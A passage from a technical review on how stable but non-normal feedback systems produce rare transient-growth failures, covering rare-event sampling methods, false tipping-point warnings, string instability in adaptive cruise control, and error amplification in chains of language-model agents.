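probability ≈ exp(−smallest action / noise strength)

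In the example, the exponent is half the square of 4.0, or 8.0. The exponential alone gives 0.00034, about five times the actual probability, because the formula omits a factor that varies more slowly. In *Accelerated Transition Rates in Generalized Kramers Problems for Non-Variational, Non-Normal Systems*, Troude and Sornette (2025) show that for linear systems in general, the smallest action depends on the inverse of the covariance matrix. Non-normality enlarges the covariance in some directions, so pushing the state far in those directions takes a smaller action.

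In a linear loop with Gaussian noise, the most likely route to the limit has the same shape for every limit. Doubling the limit to 2.6 would double every number in the table of the route, so an engineer could learn how severe failures develop by averaging over milder excursions. This scaling is not guaranteed in a nonlinear loop. *A self-similarity principle for the computation of rare event probability* (Hassanaly and Raman, 2019) tests whether less rare events can be used to find the average path to a rarer one. The tests cover a chaotic model with 32 variables and more complex systems, including a simulation of turbulent combustion with ten million variables. They show that the principle is not strictly valid in general but can still give a good approximation.

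Nonlinearity can also make an excursion permanent. In the example based on fluid flow, where the controller's response is curved, noise only has to push the state to the boundary beyond which the loop no longer recovers.

*Heavy-tailed* noise, in which very large disturbances are much more common than under the bell curve, changes how failures happen. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard example. If the noise follows this distribution and still has a standard deviation of 0.01, a disturbance of 0.168 or more occurs about once in 11,000 steps. One large disturbance is then the most likely cause of failure, and an investigator would find it in the record.

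The Gaussian figures in the table include every combination of disturbances, while the heavy-tailed figures are estimates that count only failures from a single large disturbance.

| | Gaussian noise | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beyond the limit at a given step, example loop | 0.000063 | 0.0013 |
| The same, uncoupled loop | 10⁻⁶⁹⁹ | 0.0000007 |
| Effect of 10 percent more amplification | 4.4 times as likely | 1.3 times as likely |

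Heavy tails make the example loop fail about 20 times as often, even with the same standard deviation, so an engineer who extrapolated from the standard deviation would badly underestimate the risk. But they also make the failure probability much less sensitive to amplification, since it then rises only with the cube of the amplification. The loop's non-normality therefore raises the failure probability by the largest factor when failures require many small disturbances to combine.

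### Escape from a stable state

Some nonlinear systems have two stable states, and strong enough noise can carry them from one to the other. In Kramers' classical model, random kicks occasionally drive a ball from one valley over a ridge into the next. The escape rate is proportional to exp(−ΔU/δ), where ΔU is the height of the ridge and δ is the strength of the noise.

Later in 2025, Troude and Sornette, in *Phase Transitions Without Instability*, extended this formula to non-normal systems. In their two-variable model, one variable drives the other strongly and receives only weak feedback. The driving variable passes its own noise on in magnified form, so the other variable behaves as if it had the noise strength

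δ_eff = δ[1 + (κ/κ_c)²]

Here κ measures the imbalance between the two couplings, and κ_c is the recovery rate of the driving variable divided by the strength of its effect. Even if the ridge stays the same height, the stronger effective noise carries the state over it more often. With δ = 0.01, increasing κ/κ_c from 0.1 to 5 multiplies the effective noise by about 26, which raises the predicted escape rate from about 10⁻⁷ to about 0.1 per unit of time. Both states remain stable throughout, so an eigenvalue test would not detect the change.

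Troude and Sornette report excellent agreement between the formula and simulations. But each simulation covered 100,000 time units, and at an escape rate of 10⁻⁷ the average wait for an escape is ten million time units. The agreement therefore supports the formula at higher rates but provides little evidence about the rarest escapes, which matter most for safety.

They also describe κ_c as the threshold of a new kind of phase transition, but the apparent threshold depends partly on how long the simulation runs. Their simulated system stayed near one of the two states below κ_c and moved freely between them above it. However, the formula for the escape rate changes smoothly with κ, and a system with a low rate would also visit both states equally if the simulation ran long enough.

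The simple formula also assumes that the driving variable recovers much faster than the other one, but the two variables in the example loop recover equally fast. Applying the formula there would give the first variable a standard deviation of 0.46 instead of 0.325. Because small errors in the effective noise cause large errors in the failure rate, the resulting failure probability would be about 70 times too high.

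The main application is DNA methylation, a chemical marking of genes that can change faster than the classical theory predicts. An existing model lacked the required amplification, so Troude and Sornette added it. The modified model shows that non-normality could explain the observed speed, but it is not evidence that it does. Troude and Sornette also note in their earlier paper that the exponential formula no longer applies once the effective noise exceeds the height of the ridge. Escapes are then frequent, which again limits hidden failures to an intermediate range of amplification.

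### False signs of a tipping point

A *tipping point*, or bifurcation, is a value of some slowly changing condition at which a steady state loses its stability. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers from disturbances more slowly, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. This produces two widely used warning signs. The variance rises because disturbances last longer and accumulate, and successive measurements become more alike.

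Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, show that a stable non-normal system can produce both signs without approaching a tipping point. They reduce the problem to two variables, n and r:

n′ = −αn + r/κ + noise

r′ = κn − αr + noise

The eigenvalues are −α + 1 and −α − 1 for every κ, so the system is stable whenever α is greater than 1. If both noises have strength δ, the variance of r is

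(δ/α) × [1 + (κ² + 1)/(2(α² − 1))]

For α = 2, raising κ from 1 to 10 increases this variance about 13-fold, although the eigenvalues stay at −1 and −3. An observer who saw only r and assumed a one-variable system would conclude that the recovery rate had fallen by about 93 percent.

The second sign adds little independent evidence. Troude and colleagues measure the correlation time by how fast the correlation first falls as the time between two measurements increases. In their model, this time equals the variance divided by δ, so the two signs are proportional if the noise level is constant.

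In one test, they simulated two ten-variable systems with identical eigenvalues from −10 to −1, one normal and one with κ = 30. The non-normal system produced large bursts, during which the fitted recovery rate approached zero and the variance rose. In another, they compared a stable system whose κ increased over time with four standard models approaching a real bifurcation. Both warning signs followed similar trends in all five. They had chosen κ at each moment to match the expected variance, so this agreement shows that a stable system can imitate one approaching a bifurcation but doesn't show that this is common.

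The evidence from nature consists of brain recordings from one epileptic patient. In the recording examined most closely, the estimated κ rose at the start of a seizure and stayed high after it ended. It also rose on average across the patient's six seizures. During the seizure, activity in the direction of n preceded the overall signal by about 0.1 seconds. The rise in κ coincided with the seizure, so it gave no warning and could be an effect of the seizure rather than its cause.

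Saiprasad and colleagues later studied more patients and found a weaker pattern. They estimated a related index, scaled so that amplification begins at 1. When they pooled seizures across patients, the index was already near 1 before the seizures and rose only modestly. The evidence was stronger for electrical activity in the uterus, where the index was higher during active periods across 123 recordings from 45 people. They stress that none of their examples is a detector.

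In *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions*, Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion for systems that change over time. Apart from the variance that new noise adds, the total variance can grow only while the logarithmic norm is positive, which can happen even while all eigenvalues are stable. They propose using the resulting signals to anticipate waves of infection, even where the disease has no tipping point. They also extend the theory to matrices that Troude and colleagues exclude, those without a full set of eigenvectors, such as the matrix of the example loop. For such a matrix, κ is infinite even when the coupling is weak, so κ alone does not measure the danger.

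### What this means for monitoring

The example loop can also produce both false signs. The table shows how it behaves when independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 enters both variables.

| Coupling | Spectral radius | Standard deviation of the first variable | Correlation between successive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.932 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.084 | 0.987 |
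| 2 | 0.9 | 0.326 | 0.994 |

In a one-variable loop, the correlation between successive values equals the fraction of a disturbance that remains after each step. Someone who watched only the first variable as the coupling increased would conclude that this fraction had risen from 0.9 to 0.994 and that the loop was about to become unstable.

Correlations over longer intervals can expose the mistake. If the factor were 0.994, values 20 steps apart would have a correlation of 0.89. In the example loop their correlation is 0.38, because disturbances eventually decay at the rate set by the eigenvalue of 0.9. Measuring more than one variable also helps. When noise enters only the second variable, the two variables have a correlation of 0.67 at the same step, but the second variable has a correlation of 0.86 with the first variable's value five steps later. Troude and colleagues found the same kind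 of lead in the brain recordings.

Rising variance can signal a higher risk of failure even when the system is not approaching a tipping point. Raising the coupling from 2 to 2.2 brings no eigenvalue closer to instability, but it increases the scatter by 10 percent and makes failure about four times as likely. An operator who dismissed the rising variance as a false alarm because the eigenvalues had not changed would miss this increase in risk.

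Monitors that look for trends can also miss failures. When noise alone causes a failure in an unchanged loop, the underlying variance and recovery rate are the same before the failure as at any other time. Field results are mixed even where researchers expect a trend. For example, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that critical slowing down gave no usable warning of honey bee colony collapse.

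*Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, by van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, considers such signals for feedback systems, including aircraft and autonomous robots, in which gradual damage makes control fragile and invalidates the model used to calculate safe limits. Damage to the example loop could strengthen the coupling, which makes failures more frequent but leaves the loop stable, or add a stray gain of 0.005, which removes its stability. Both changes raise the variance, but only the loss of stability is a tipping point.

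## Simulation studies: how well tests find these failures

A tester who does not know a loop's matrix or its noise cannot calculate the failure probability and has to estimate it, most simply by running the controller many times and counting the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. After n clean runs, the tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 3/n. A hundred clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent, and it takes three million clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a million.

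### What plain trials miss

With the noise and limits used earlier, the example loop has a probability of about 0.000063 of being beyond a limit at a given step, so ten thousand independent spot checks would find no failures 53 percent of the time. Measuring the failure rate takes far more checks than finding a single failure. Beck and Zuev give the relative error of a plain count as about 1/√(np), where n is the number of checks and p is the failure probability, so an estimate with a 10 percent error takes about 1.6 million checks.

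How often the tester checks a run also matters. Values of the first variable 50 steps apart are nearly independent, with a correlation of 0.03, so the ten thousand checks could be spread over 500,000 steps. A tester who checked all of those steps would expect to see five or six separate excursions beyond the limits, and would have a 0.4 percent chance of seeing none. Because temporary growth is brief, a tester should record the largest deviation in each run rather than check the state only occasionally or at the end.

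### Controllers that pass the eigenvalue test

In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (2021), Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang compared an eigenvalue test with simulated failures. Their system was a 64-variable approximation of a fluid-like equation that is unstable without control. They trained neural networks of several designs to imitate the optimal controller, with ten networks per design at each of five training set sizes. They computed the eigenvalues of each closed loop near its resting state, then simulated the loop from 100 random starting states at the edge of the training region.

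The QRnet design combines a neural network with a linear quadratic regulator. All 50 QRnet controllers passed the eigenvalue test, but two failed to stabilize the system in simulation. Standard networks needed much more data to pass either test, and some failed in simulation despite high accuracy on the test data. One of these followed the optimal path closely until about time 15 and then became unstable. Two newer designs passed both tests every time. By the 3/n rule, however, 100 runs without a failure only limit each controller's failure rate to about 3 percent for starting states of that size.

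The two QRnet failures confirm that an eigenvalue test can miss a failure, but they don't show what caused it. The runs started far from the resting state, where the linear approximation may not hold, so temporary growth in the linear model may not be the cause. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues had the exact matrix of every loop and could have computed its peak gain, but they reported only the eigenvalue with the largest real part. They also scored each run by its final state, so a run that strayed far and then recovered would count as a success.

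Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the accurate networks that failed. Stability depends on the largest error the network makes anywhere, and randomly chosen test points tend to miss it. If the error is dangerously large in one state out of a thousand, 400 independent test points will all miss those states 67 percent of the time. The test set had 66,060 points, but they were far from independent because they came from only 400 runs. The researchers recommend searching for the largest error by optimization instead.

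### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so:

1. Draw the disturbances from an altered distribution under which the loop often fails.
2. Run the loop and note whether it fails.
3. Give each failure a weight, equal to the probability density of its disturbances under the true distribution divided by their density under the altered one.
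4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the total number of runs.

If the altered distribution can produce every sequence of disturbances that leads to failure, the result is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true failure probability.

In the example loop, the tester can base a good altered distribution on the most likely route to failure. The tester adds that route to the ordinary noise, pushing upward in half of the runs and downward in the other half. About half of the runs then end beyond a limit, and each of these has a weight of 0.0007 or less. An estimate with a 10 percent error takes about 450 runs instead of 1.6 million.

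A tester who forgot the lower limit and always pushed upward would almost certainly get an answer near 0.000031, half the true value. Nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. Beck and Zuev demonstrate the same trap on the Lorenz system, driven by random noise, where failure means leaving a region that the undisturbed system never leaves. The failing disturbances form two separate groups that are roughly mirror images. Beck and Zuev repeated each estimate 100 times:

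| Method | Average estimate | Spread between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain trials | 0.0034 | 17% |
| Sampling around both groups, centered on a likely failure | 0.0034 | 8.3% |
| Sampling around both groups, centered on an arbitrary failure | 0.0032 | 132% |
| Sampling around one group only | 0.0018 | 5.5% |

The method with the most consistent results misses half of the failures. A small spread in results therefore doesn't prove that a method is accurate, especially for a learned controller whose failure modes nobody has listed.

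Importance sampling also becomes harder as the number of random inputs grows. When Beck and Zuev lengthened the runs from 10 random inputs to 100, the method that had worked best gave an estimate well below the true probability. A 1,000-step run with one disturbance per step has 1,000 inputs. Linear loops with Gaussian noise are an exception. For these, Beck and Zuev describe a method whose relative error after n runs is about 1/√n, however rare the failure, so 100 runs give an error of about 10 percent. The method requires knowing the loop's response, which a tester of a learned controller would first have to estimate.

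### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* does not alter the disturbances. It reaches a rare failure through a series of milder excursions, each only slightly rarer than the last. The tester chooses a *score*, a number that is supposed to measure how close a state is to failure. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities*, describe a version that works as follows, here with 100 runs:

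1. Simulate 100 runs and record the highest score that each one reaches.
2. Discard the run with the lowest maximum. Choose one of the others at random and copy it up to the moment when it first exceeded that maximum. Continue the copy from there with fresh noise.
3. Multiply the estimated probability, which starts at 1, by 99/100.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every run has reached a chosen top level, then multiply the estimate by the fraction of runs that actually fail.

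Estimating a failure probability of 0.000063 takes about 960 replacements, because 0.99^960 is roughly 0.000063. Bréhier and Lelièvre quote a theorem that the estimate is unbiased for any number of runs and any score, if every failing run reaches the top level and the procedure always ends. Testers can therefore average results from many computers and repeat the estimate with a different score as a check.

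The gain over plain trials depends on how rare the failure is. Beck and Zuev give an approximate formula for this gain in *subset simulation*, a closely related method. The formula gives a gain of about 800 for a probability of one in a million, about 27 for 0.000063, and none for 1 percent. A run of 1,000 steps in the example loop fails about 1 percent of the time, so plain trials are the better choice there if the tester watches every step.

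An unbiased method can still give a bad estimate most of the time. Bréhier and Lelièvre consider failures defined by a value at the end of a run and score each copy by its present value. If every copy passes the limit but falls back before the end, the procedure returns an estimate of zero. Loops with temporary growth are prone to this because their excursions rise and then decay. Bréhier and Lelièvre construct scores that also depend on the time remaining. With these scores, the estimate is never zero as long as the procedure finishes.

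### When the score favors the wrong runs

In the example loop, the present size of the first variable is a poor score for how close a state is to failure, even though that is the variable with the limit. From the state (0, 0.2), the first variable starts at zero but passes the limit of 1.3 at step 5 and reaches 1.55. The state (1, 0) has a much higher score, but it decays if nothing else disturbs it.

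| State | Present size of first variable | Highest later value without new noise | Chance of being beyond a limit ten steps later, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0000001 |
| (1.1, 0) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.0000004 |
| (0.93, 0.072) | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.012 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0 | 1.55 | 0.91 |

With noise of 0.01, the second variable would need an unusual outside push to be as large as 0.2. The third state is realistic, because it lies on the most likely route to failure, ten steps before the limit. A system in that state is about 90,000 times as likely to be beyond a limit ten steps later as a system at (1, 0), even though its first variable is smaller.

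This does the most harm in versions of splitting that select runs at fixed times. Hassanaly and Raman study one that, at regular intervals, copies the runs that have moved toward the rare event and drops the others. If this version ranked the four states by the present size of the first variable, it would copy the two that are on their way down and drop the two that are heading for failure. The version that Bréhier and Lelièvre describe finishes each run before scoring it, so it would keep a run that passed through (0, 0.2). But it would still restart its copies at the wrong moments, for example when the first variable had just peaked.

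A better score takes the growth still to come into account. For a loop with matrix A, it could be

s(x) = the largest value of |c A^k x| over all k ≥ 0

where c selects the variable with the limit. This is the third column of the table, and it correctly puts (0, 0.2) first. It still ranks (1.1, 0) above (0.93, 0.072), because it counts the present value and ignores the noise that will arrive later. The last column corrects this mistake. In a linear loop, the tester can calculate it from the powers of A and the strength of the noise.

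The ideal score is the *committor*, the probability that a run will exceed the limit before it ends, given its present state. Splitting with this score gives the smallest possible variance. But anyone who knew the committor would already know the failure probability, so in practice testers have to approximate it. The growth formula, applied to a learned controller's local matrix, could give a rough approximation. This suggestion is based on the linear example, and nobody in the studies described here has tried it on a trained policy.

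Hassanaly and Raman improve the selection differently, by using the average path that leads to the event. In their chaotic model, stronger selection under a fixed rule reached more extreme values but quickly discarded most of the original runs, leaving too few different routes. They instead varied the strength of selection according to how far the average path lies from ordinary behavior at each moment. This gave savings at higher probabilities than the fixed rule, which helped only below one in a million. However, finding the average path took a million ordinary runs, so they tried to infer it from milder events.

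### Extremes that are over too soon

Even with a sensible score, splitting can fail if it branches too late. Finkel and O'Gorman (2024) studied this problem for sudden weather extremes, such as cloudbursts, in *Bringing statistics to storylines*. They looked for rare peaks of energy at a single location in the Lorenz-96 model, a simplified atmosphere in which chaotic waves travel around a ring of 40 variables.

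Standard splitting starts a copy when the original run crosses the current level. In this model, the peak passes soon afterwards, before the copy has had time to diverge, so the copy repeats almost the same peak. With weak noise, individual estimates barely improved on the initial runs, and even the combined estimate badly understated how large the rarest peaks could be.

Finkel and O'Gorman start the copy earlier, which gives small differences time to grow. If the copy never reaches the level that the original reached, they reject it and count the original twice, which keeps the statistics correct. The best head start rose from zero with the strongest noise to 1.4 time units (about a week on the model's usual time scale) with the weakest. With early branching, sampling was roughly ten times as efficient as direct simulation. The combined estimate stayed accurate for peaks that occur about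 once in ten million time units.

Single estimates were still unreliable, since most were too low and a few were much too high. Finkel and O'Gorman compare this to tossing a coin that lands heads once in a thousand tosses. Nine out of ten experiments with 100 tosses give an estimate of zero, and the tenth gives one that is ten times too high. They therefore combined 56 separate estimates for each setting. They also found that a good head start roughly matches the time that slightly different runs take to drift three eighths of the way to being unrelated, so choosing it takes little computation.

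The example loop is not chaotic, but it has a similar delay. Growth takes nine or ten steps to peak, while an excursion beyond the limit lasts only five or six. If the copies get fresh noise when the first variable crosses a level, they spread by only 0.086 after five steps. If the fresh noise starts ten steps earlier, the spread at the same moment is 0.25. For a controller with strong temporary growth, the time growth takes to peak is therefore a natural first guess for the head start.

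### Sampling guided by growth rates

In a deterministic system there is no noise to change, so the tester has to look for rare starting states. Leitão, Viana Parente Lopes and Altmann (2017), in *Importance Sampling of Rare Events in Chaotic Systems*, do this with a random walk. They propose a new starting state based on the current one, simulate the resulting run, and accept or reject the proposal by a rule that favors rare outcomes. They then correct their estimates for the bias this rule introduces.

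If the proposed change is too large, the new run soon has nothing in common with the old one and the search is no better than random guessing, while too small a change leaves the two runs almost identical. Leitão and colleagues set the size from the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*, the average exponential rate at which nearby paths separate over a limited time. If paths separate at a rate of 0.5 per step and should stay together for 20 steps, the change has to be about e^(−10), or 0.00005.

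The method was tested on simple chaotic maps, where it searched for runs with unusually strong or weak chaos and runs that stay unusually long in one region. The number of samples needed to find the rarest runs grew roughly with the square or cube of the run's length, compared with exponential growth for random starting states. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the number of samples by about four to eight, while random sampling needs the square of its original number. In one map, the method worked only when it combined small changes with larger jumps along the path, because the search got stuck with small changes alone.

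The method would need a different growth measure to find transient amplification. Leitão and colleagues define the growth rate by the largest eigenvalue of the product of matrices along the path. In the example loop, this gives −0.105 per step for runs of any length. The norm of the same product gives +0.23 per step over the first nine steps, so a search guided by the eigenvalue would miss this growth.

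### Growth directions as warnings

A growth measure could also warn of a failure while the system is running. In *Dynamical indicators for the prediction of bursting phenomena in high-dimensional systems*, Farazmand and Sapsis (2016) follow a small set of directions, called *optimally time-dependent modes*, along the system's path. These directions evolve under the linearized equations as small disturbances would, except that a correction keeps them perpendicular to each other and of length 1. Without the correction, they would all collapse onto the same line. The modes tend to turn toward the directions in which disturbances are growing.

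The warning signal is the fastest momentary growth rate within the space that these modes span, which is the logarithmic norm restricted to that space. For a single mode v and local matrix L, the signal is vᵀLv.

Farazmand and Sapsis illustrate the method with a three-variable system that is calm for long periods and then bursts. The single mode turned sharply at about time 550, and the signal stayed positive from then until the first burst at about time 950. This long warning is not evidence about transient amplification, because the burst comes from a steady state with an unstable eigenvalue of 0.1, and the matrices at both steady states are normal.

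*Complementing dynamical equations with data in adaptive reduced-order subspaces* (Sapsis, 2021) reports a more relevant simulation, in which a controller pushes against the modes of a channel flow whenever they indicate growth. At a Reynolds number of 7,000, a particular disturbance can grow about a thousandfold before it decays, and a large enough one makes the flow turbulent. A controller based on one mode suppressed the growth and prevented turbulence, but a controller based on the most unstable eigenvector did neither. The simulated controller could observe and push on every variable of the flow, unlike controllers that act only at the walls.

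The modes also have a weakness in loops that stay near a steady state, where they gradually line up with the eigenvectors that decay most slowly. In the continuous-time system whose matrix has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −2), a single mode settles along (1, 0) and the signal settles at −1, although a new disturbance could still grow 2.56-fold. Following two modes would cover both variables and give a signal of 3.5, which correctly shows that the loop can amplify. But this signal cannot show when a failure is coming, because the matrix never changes and so the signal stays constant. For such a loop, a monitor has to check whether the present deviation points in a dangerous direction, as the growth-based score does.

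Growth-based warnings should also have to outperform simpler ones. *Data-driven low-dimensional dynamic model of Kolmogorov flow* (2022) compared several predictors of bursts in a turbulent flow. The strength of one large-scale wave pattern predicted bursts better than that of another pattern that earlier research had singled out. A standard linear summary of the flow predicted them as well as one learned by a neural network.

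Computing the modes normally requires the system's equations, which testers of learned controllers often lack. Sapsis also describes neural networks that learn the modes from recorded states, by comparing each state with similar ones elsewhere in the record. In a six-variable model of the atmosphere, a network trained on 50 points from one episode of blocked winds reproduced the leading mode in later episodes, but did poorly in the chaotic periods between them. That would be a serious limitation for safety, since a failure may begin in conditions the network has not seen.

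### Searching for failures of learned agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied failure search to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents either drove a simulated car, failing if it hit a wall, or controlled a simulated human body, failing if it fell over. A typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need 330,000 episodes without a failure to show that the failure rate is lower than that, which is more than the 300,000 episodes used for training.

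To find failures faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, which were the shape of the track or the body's initial posture. The final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. The search draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. They tested five agents of each kind.

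| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

Each cell shows the median, followed by the range across all five agents. A simpler search, which reran the humanoid from starting conditions that had caused failures in training, still took a median of about 10,000 episodes. These are strong results for finding failures, although the agents were simple by current standards.

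Finding a failure gives little information about how often failures happen, so Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling. They accept a starting condition for testing with probability √f, where f is its predicted chance of failure, and divide each failure's weight by √f. A condition with a 100 percent predicted risk is then tested ten times as often as one with a 1 percent risk, rather than a hundred times as often. The square root is the best choice when a run's outcome also depends on randomness that the tester cannot control. A poor predictor makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it, provided f never gets too close to zero.

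Guided search of this kind would find some failures caused by temporary growth but miss others. If a particular starting posture excites the amplifying direction, the predictor can learn to recognize it. But in the example loop, most failures come from a long run of ordinary disturbances that begins when the system is near rest. Searching over starting states has almost no advantage for these failures, because the starting state contains no information about later disturbances. To find them, the tester would also have to search over sequences of disturbances.

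Uesato and colleagues also acknowledge that the method will not work if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier, weaker agents. That could easily happen with temporary growth. An early policy might fall because it reacts too weakly, while the final policy reacts strongly and fails through peaking. Records of the early falls would then direct the search to the wrong starting conditions.

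### Failure rates and non-normality in the same controller

Neither these studies nor Wu's drone simulations measured both the failure rate and the non-normality of the same learned controllers. The sampling methods find failures efficiently, but so far they provide no evidence on whether temporary growth causes those failures.

A joint measurement would not need many runs if the tester had a good altered distribution. Suppose a tester wants to confirm from runs alone that raising the example loop's coupling from 2 to 2.2 makes failure 4.4 times as likely. The tester would need about 160,000 spot checks of the loop with the weaker coupling to expect even ten failures. With importance sampling along the most likely route to failure, about 450 runs of each loop would measure both rates to within roughly 10 percent, more than enough to detect the difference. For a trained policy, the harder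 part would be changing the coupling without also changing the eigenvalues or the controller's behavior far from its operating point.

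## Field observations: car-following systems and chains of AI agents

Researchers can look for temporary growth outside the laboratory in road traffic, because many cars now follow one another under automatic control. *Adaptive cruise control* measures the gap to the car ahead and adjusts the car's speed to maintain it. Even when each car's controller is stable, a small change in speed at the front of a line can grow as it passes from car to car, which engineers call *string instability*.

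If each car's speed swings 1.1 times as much as that of the car ahead, a swing of 1 mile per hour in the lead car becomes 6.7 miles per hour after twenty cars. By the 42nd car, the swing would exceed 50 miles per hour, enough to stop traffic that had been moving at 50. A tester who put a single car behind a leader would see a swing only 10 percent larger than the leader's, which is easy to overlook.

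### How a stable controller amplifies

A simple controller, in meters and seconds, produces this gain:

acceleration = 0.1 × gap error + 0.27 × speed difference

The gap error is the actual gap minus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. The speed difference is the speed of the car ahead minus the car's own speed.

If the car ahead holds a steady speed, every error in gap or speed dies out. The eigenvalues are −0.21 ± 0.24i, so an error shrinks by roughly two thirds every five seconds. A line of such cars has the same eigenvalues, repeated once per car, because no car responds to the cars behind it. An eigenvalue test therefore gives the same result for one car as for a hundred.

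The growth depends on how quickly the speed of the car ahead swings. At a frequency of ω radians per second, the follower's swing is g times as large, where

g² = (0.01 + 0.0729ω²) / ((0.1 − ω²)² + 0.1764ω²)

Very slow swings pass through almost unchanged, and swings that take less than about 20 seconds shrink. The gain peaks at 1.10 when one full swing takes 31 seconds. Lengthening the following time from 1.5 to just over 2.5 seconds would remove all amplification in this model, but fewer cars would fit on the road.

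The 6.7-fold growth occurs when the lead car keeps oscillating at the most amplified frequency, much like resonant amplification in a fluid. A single tap on the brakes contains many frequencies, most of which shrink, so the disturbance grows more slowly at first.

The growth is temporary only because the line has an end. If the same cars drove in a circle, the last car would influence the first, and the growth could continue. With the same controllers and settings, a circle of seven cars is stable but a circle of eight is unstable. An eigenvalue test detects the problem in the circle but not in the line.

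### Road tests

In 2021 Gunter and colleagues reported road tests of seven car models from two makers, all with commercial adaptive cruise control. They drove each one behind a lead car, fitted a simple linear model to the recordings, and found that all seven were string unstable, meaning that disturbances grow as they pass from car to car. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested lines of commercial cars and also found that their systems amplified disturbances.

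These tests make string instability a well-documented field example of growth that an eigenvalue test of the controller misses. They are weak evidence about learned controllers, though, because the systems tested were conventional engineered products. Engineers can also detect the problem without pseudospectra, by measuring the gain from one car to the next over a range of frequencies.

In November 2022 the CIRCLES project, a collaboration of American universities, carmakers and transport agencies, put 100 specially equipped cars into morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Some of their controllers were trained by reinforcement learning in simulation to smooth stop-and-go waves and save fuel. The researchers reported a trend toward lower fuel use near the controlled cars.

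The size of the effect is hard to measure on an open highway. Traffic and weather change from day to day, the equipped cars were a small share of all vehicles, and there was no identical road without them to compare against. Even a precise result would mainly show that learned controllers can reduce growth caused by human drivers. It would provide little evidence about whether those controllers have rare failures of their own.

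### Chains of language-model agents

Software developers now build systems from several *agents*, each a language model with its own role. One agent might plan a program, another write it and a third review it. Each agent reads text from earlier ones, so it may repeat their mistakes, correct them or make them worse.

Suppose five agents work in a one-way chain, and each makes the error it receives 1.5 times as large. An error of size 1 in the first agent's text becomes 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and finally 5.1 in the fifth agent's text. Let e(t) list the errors that the five agents pass on at step t. Then

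e(t+1) = W e(t)

where W has 1.5 in each position just below the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. All five eigenvalues of W are zero, whatever the gain per link. The fifth power of W is also zero, because after five steps the error has left the chain. By the eigenvalue test no system could be more stable, yet its peak gain is 5.1.

A weak return path is enough to remove this stability. If the last agent sends comments back to the first, and those comments carry just under a fifth of the last agent's error, the gain around the loop is 1.5⁴ × 0.2, or about 1, and the error never dies out.

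The one-way chain is stable over time, because every error eventually leaves it and the growth is temporary. But it is unstable from link to link, because an error grows by 50 percent at each one, without limit as the chain gets longer. The number of agents therefore matters as much as the gain, as it does for cars.

### Spectral-radius tests of agent systems

Several papers from 2026 nevertheless judge agent systems by a spectral radius. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model how a false claim spreads when agents reuse each other's text. Their matrix A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another, β is the probability that a message makes its reader adopt the claim, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. They expect early growth if β times the spectral radius of A is greater than δ.

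Their own measurements include a counterexample. They planted a random codeword in systems of five agents, ran each system for five rounds, and counted how many agents repeated the codeword, with 20 trials for each arrangement. The spectral radius is 0 for the one-way chain, 2 for the star, in which four agents exchange messages with a central one, and 4 when every agent reads every other.

| Arrangement | β × spectral radius | δ | Final share of agents with the codeword |
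|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1.34 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Fully connected | 1.48 | 0.025 | 98% |

The test predicts no early growth in the chain, but the codeword reached almost as many agents there as in the other two. The equation that Xie and colleagues fitted describes this spread well, so the error comes from reducing the equation to a spectral radius. For small adoption probabilities, the only eigenvalue of the chain's update matrix is 0.995. Yet starting from one agent, the sum of the probabilities would grow 13-fold in four rounds if each probability were not capped at 1.

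How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice in teams with a coordinating agent. In one software framework, the notice reached every agent when it started with the coordinator, but only 9.7 percent of agents when it started with a worker. In a second framework, the figures were 100 and 15.9 percent.

A matrix of ones and zeros gives equal weight to messages to and from the coordinator, which makes the star's matrix normal. The measurements suggest that influence is much stronger in one direction. If an error passed in full from a coordinator to three workers but only a tenth of it came back from each, the spectral radius would be 0.55, but an error in the coordinator would still grow 1.7-fold in length in one step before it decayed.

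*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) states that, apart from new errors, the amount of false content in its model after t rounds is at most the starting amount times the spectral radius to the power t. This bound holds for normal matrices but not in general. For the example loop, it would limit a disturbance of length 1 to 0.39 after nine steps, but the true maximum is 7.77. For the five-agent chain, it would put the error at zero after one step.

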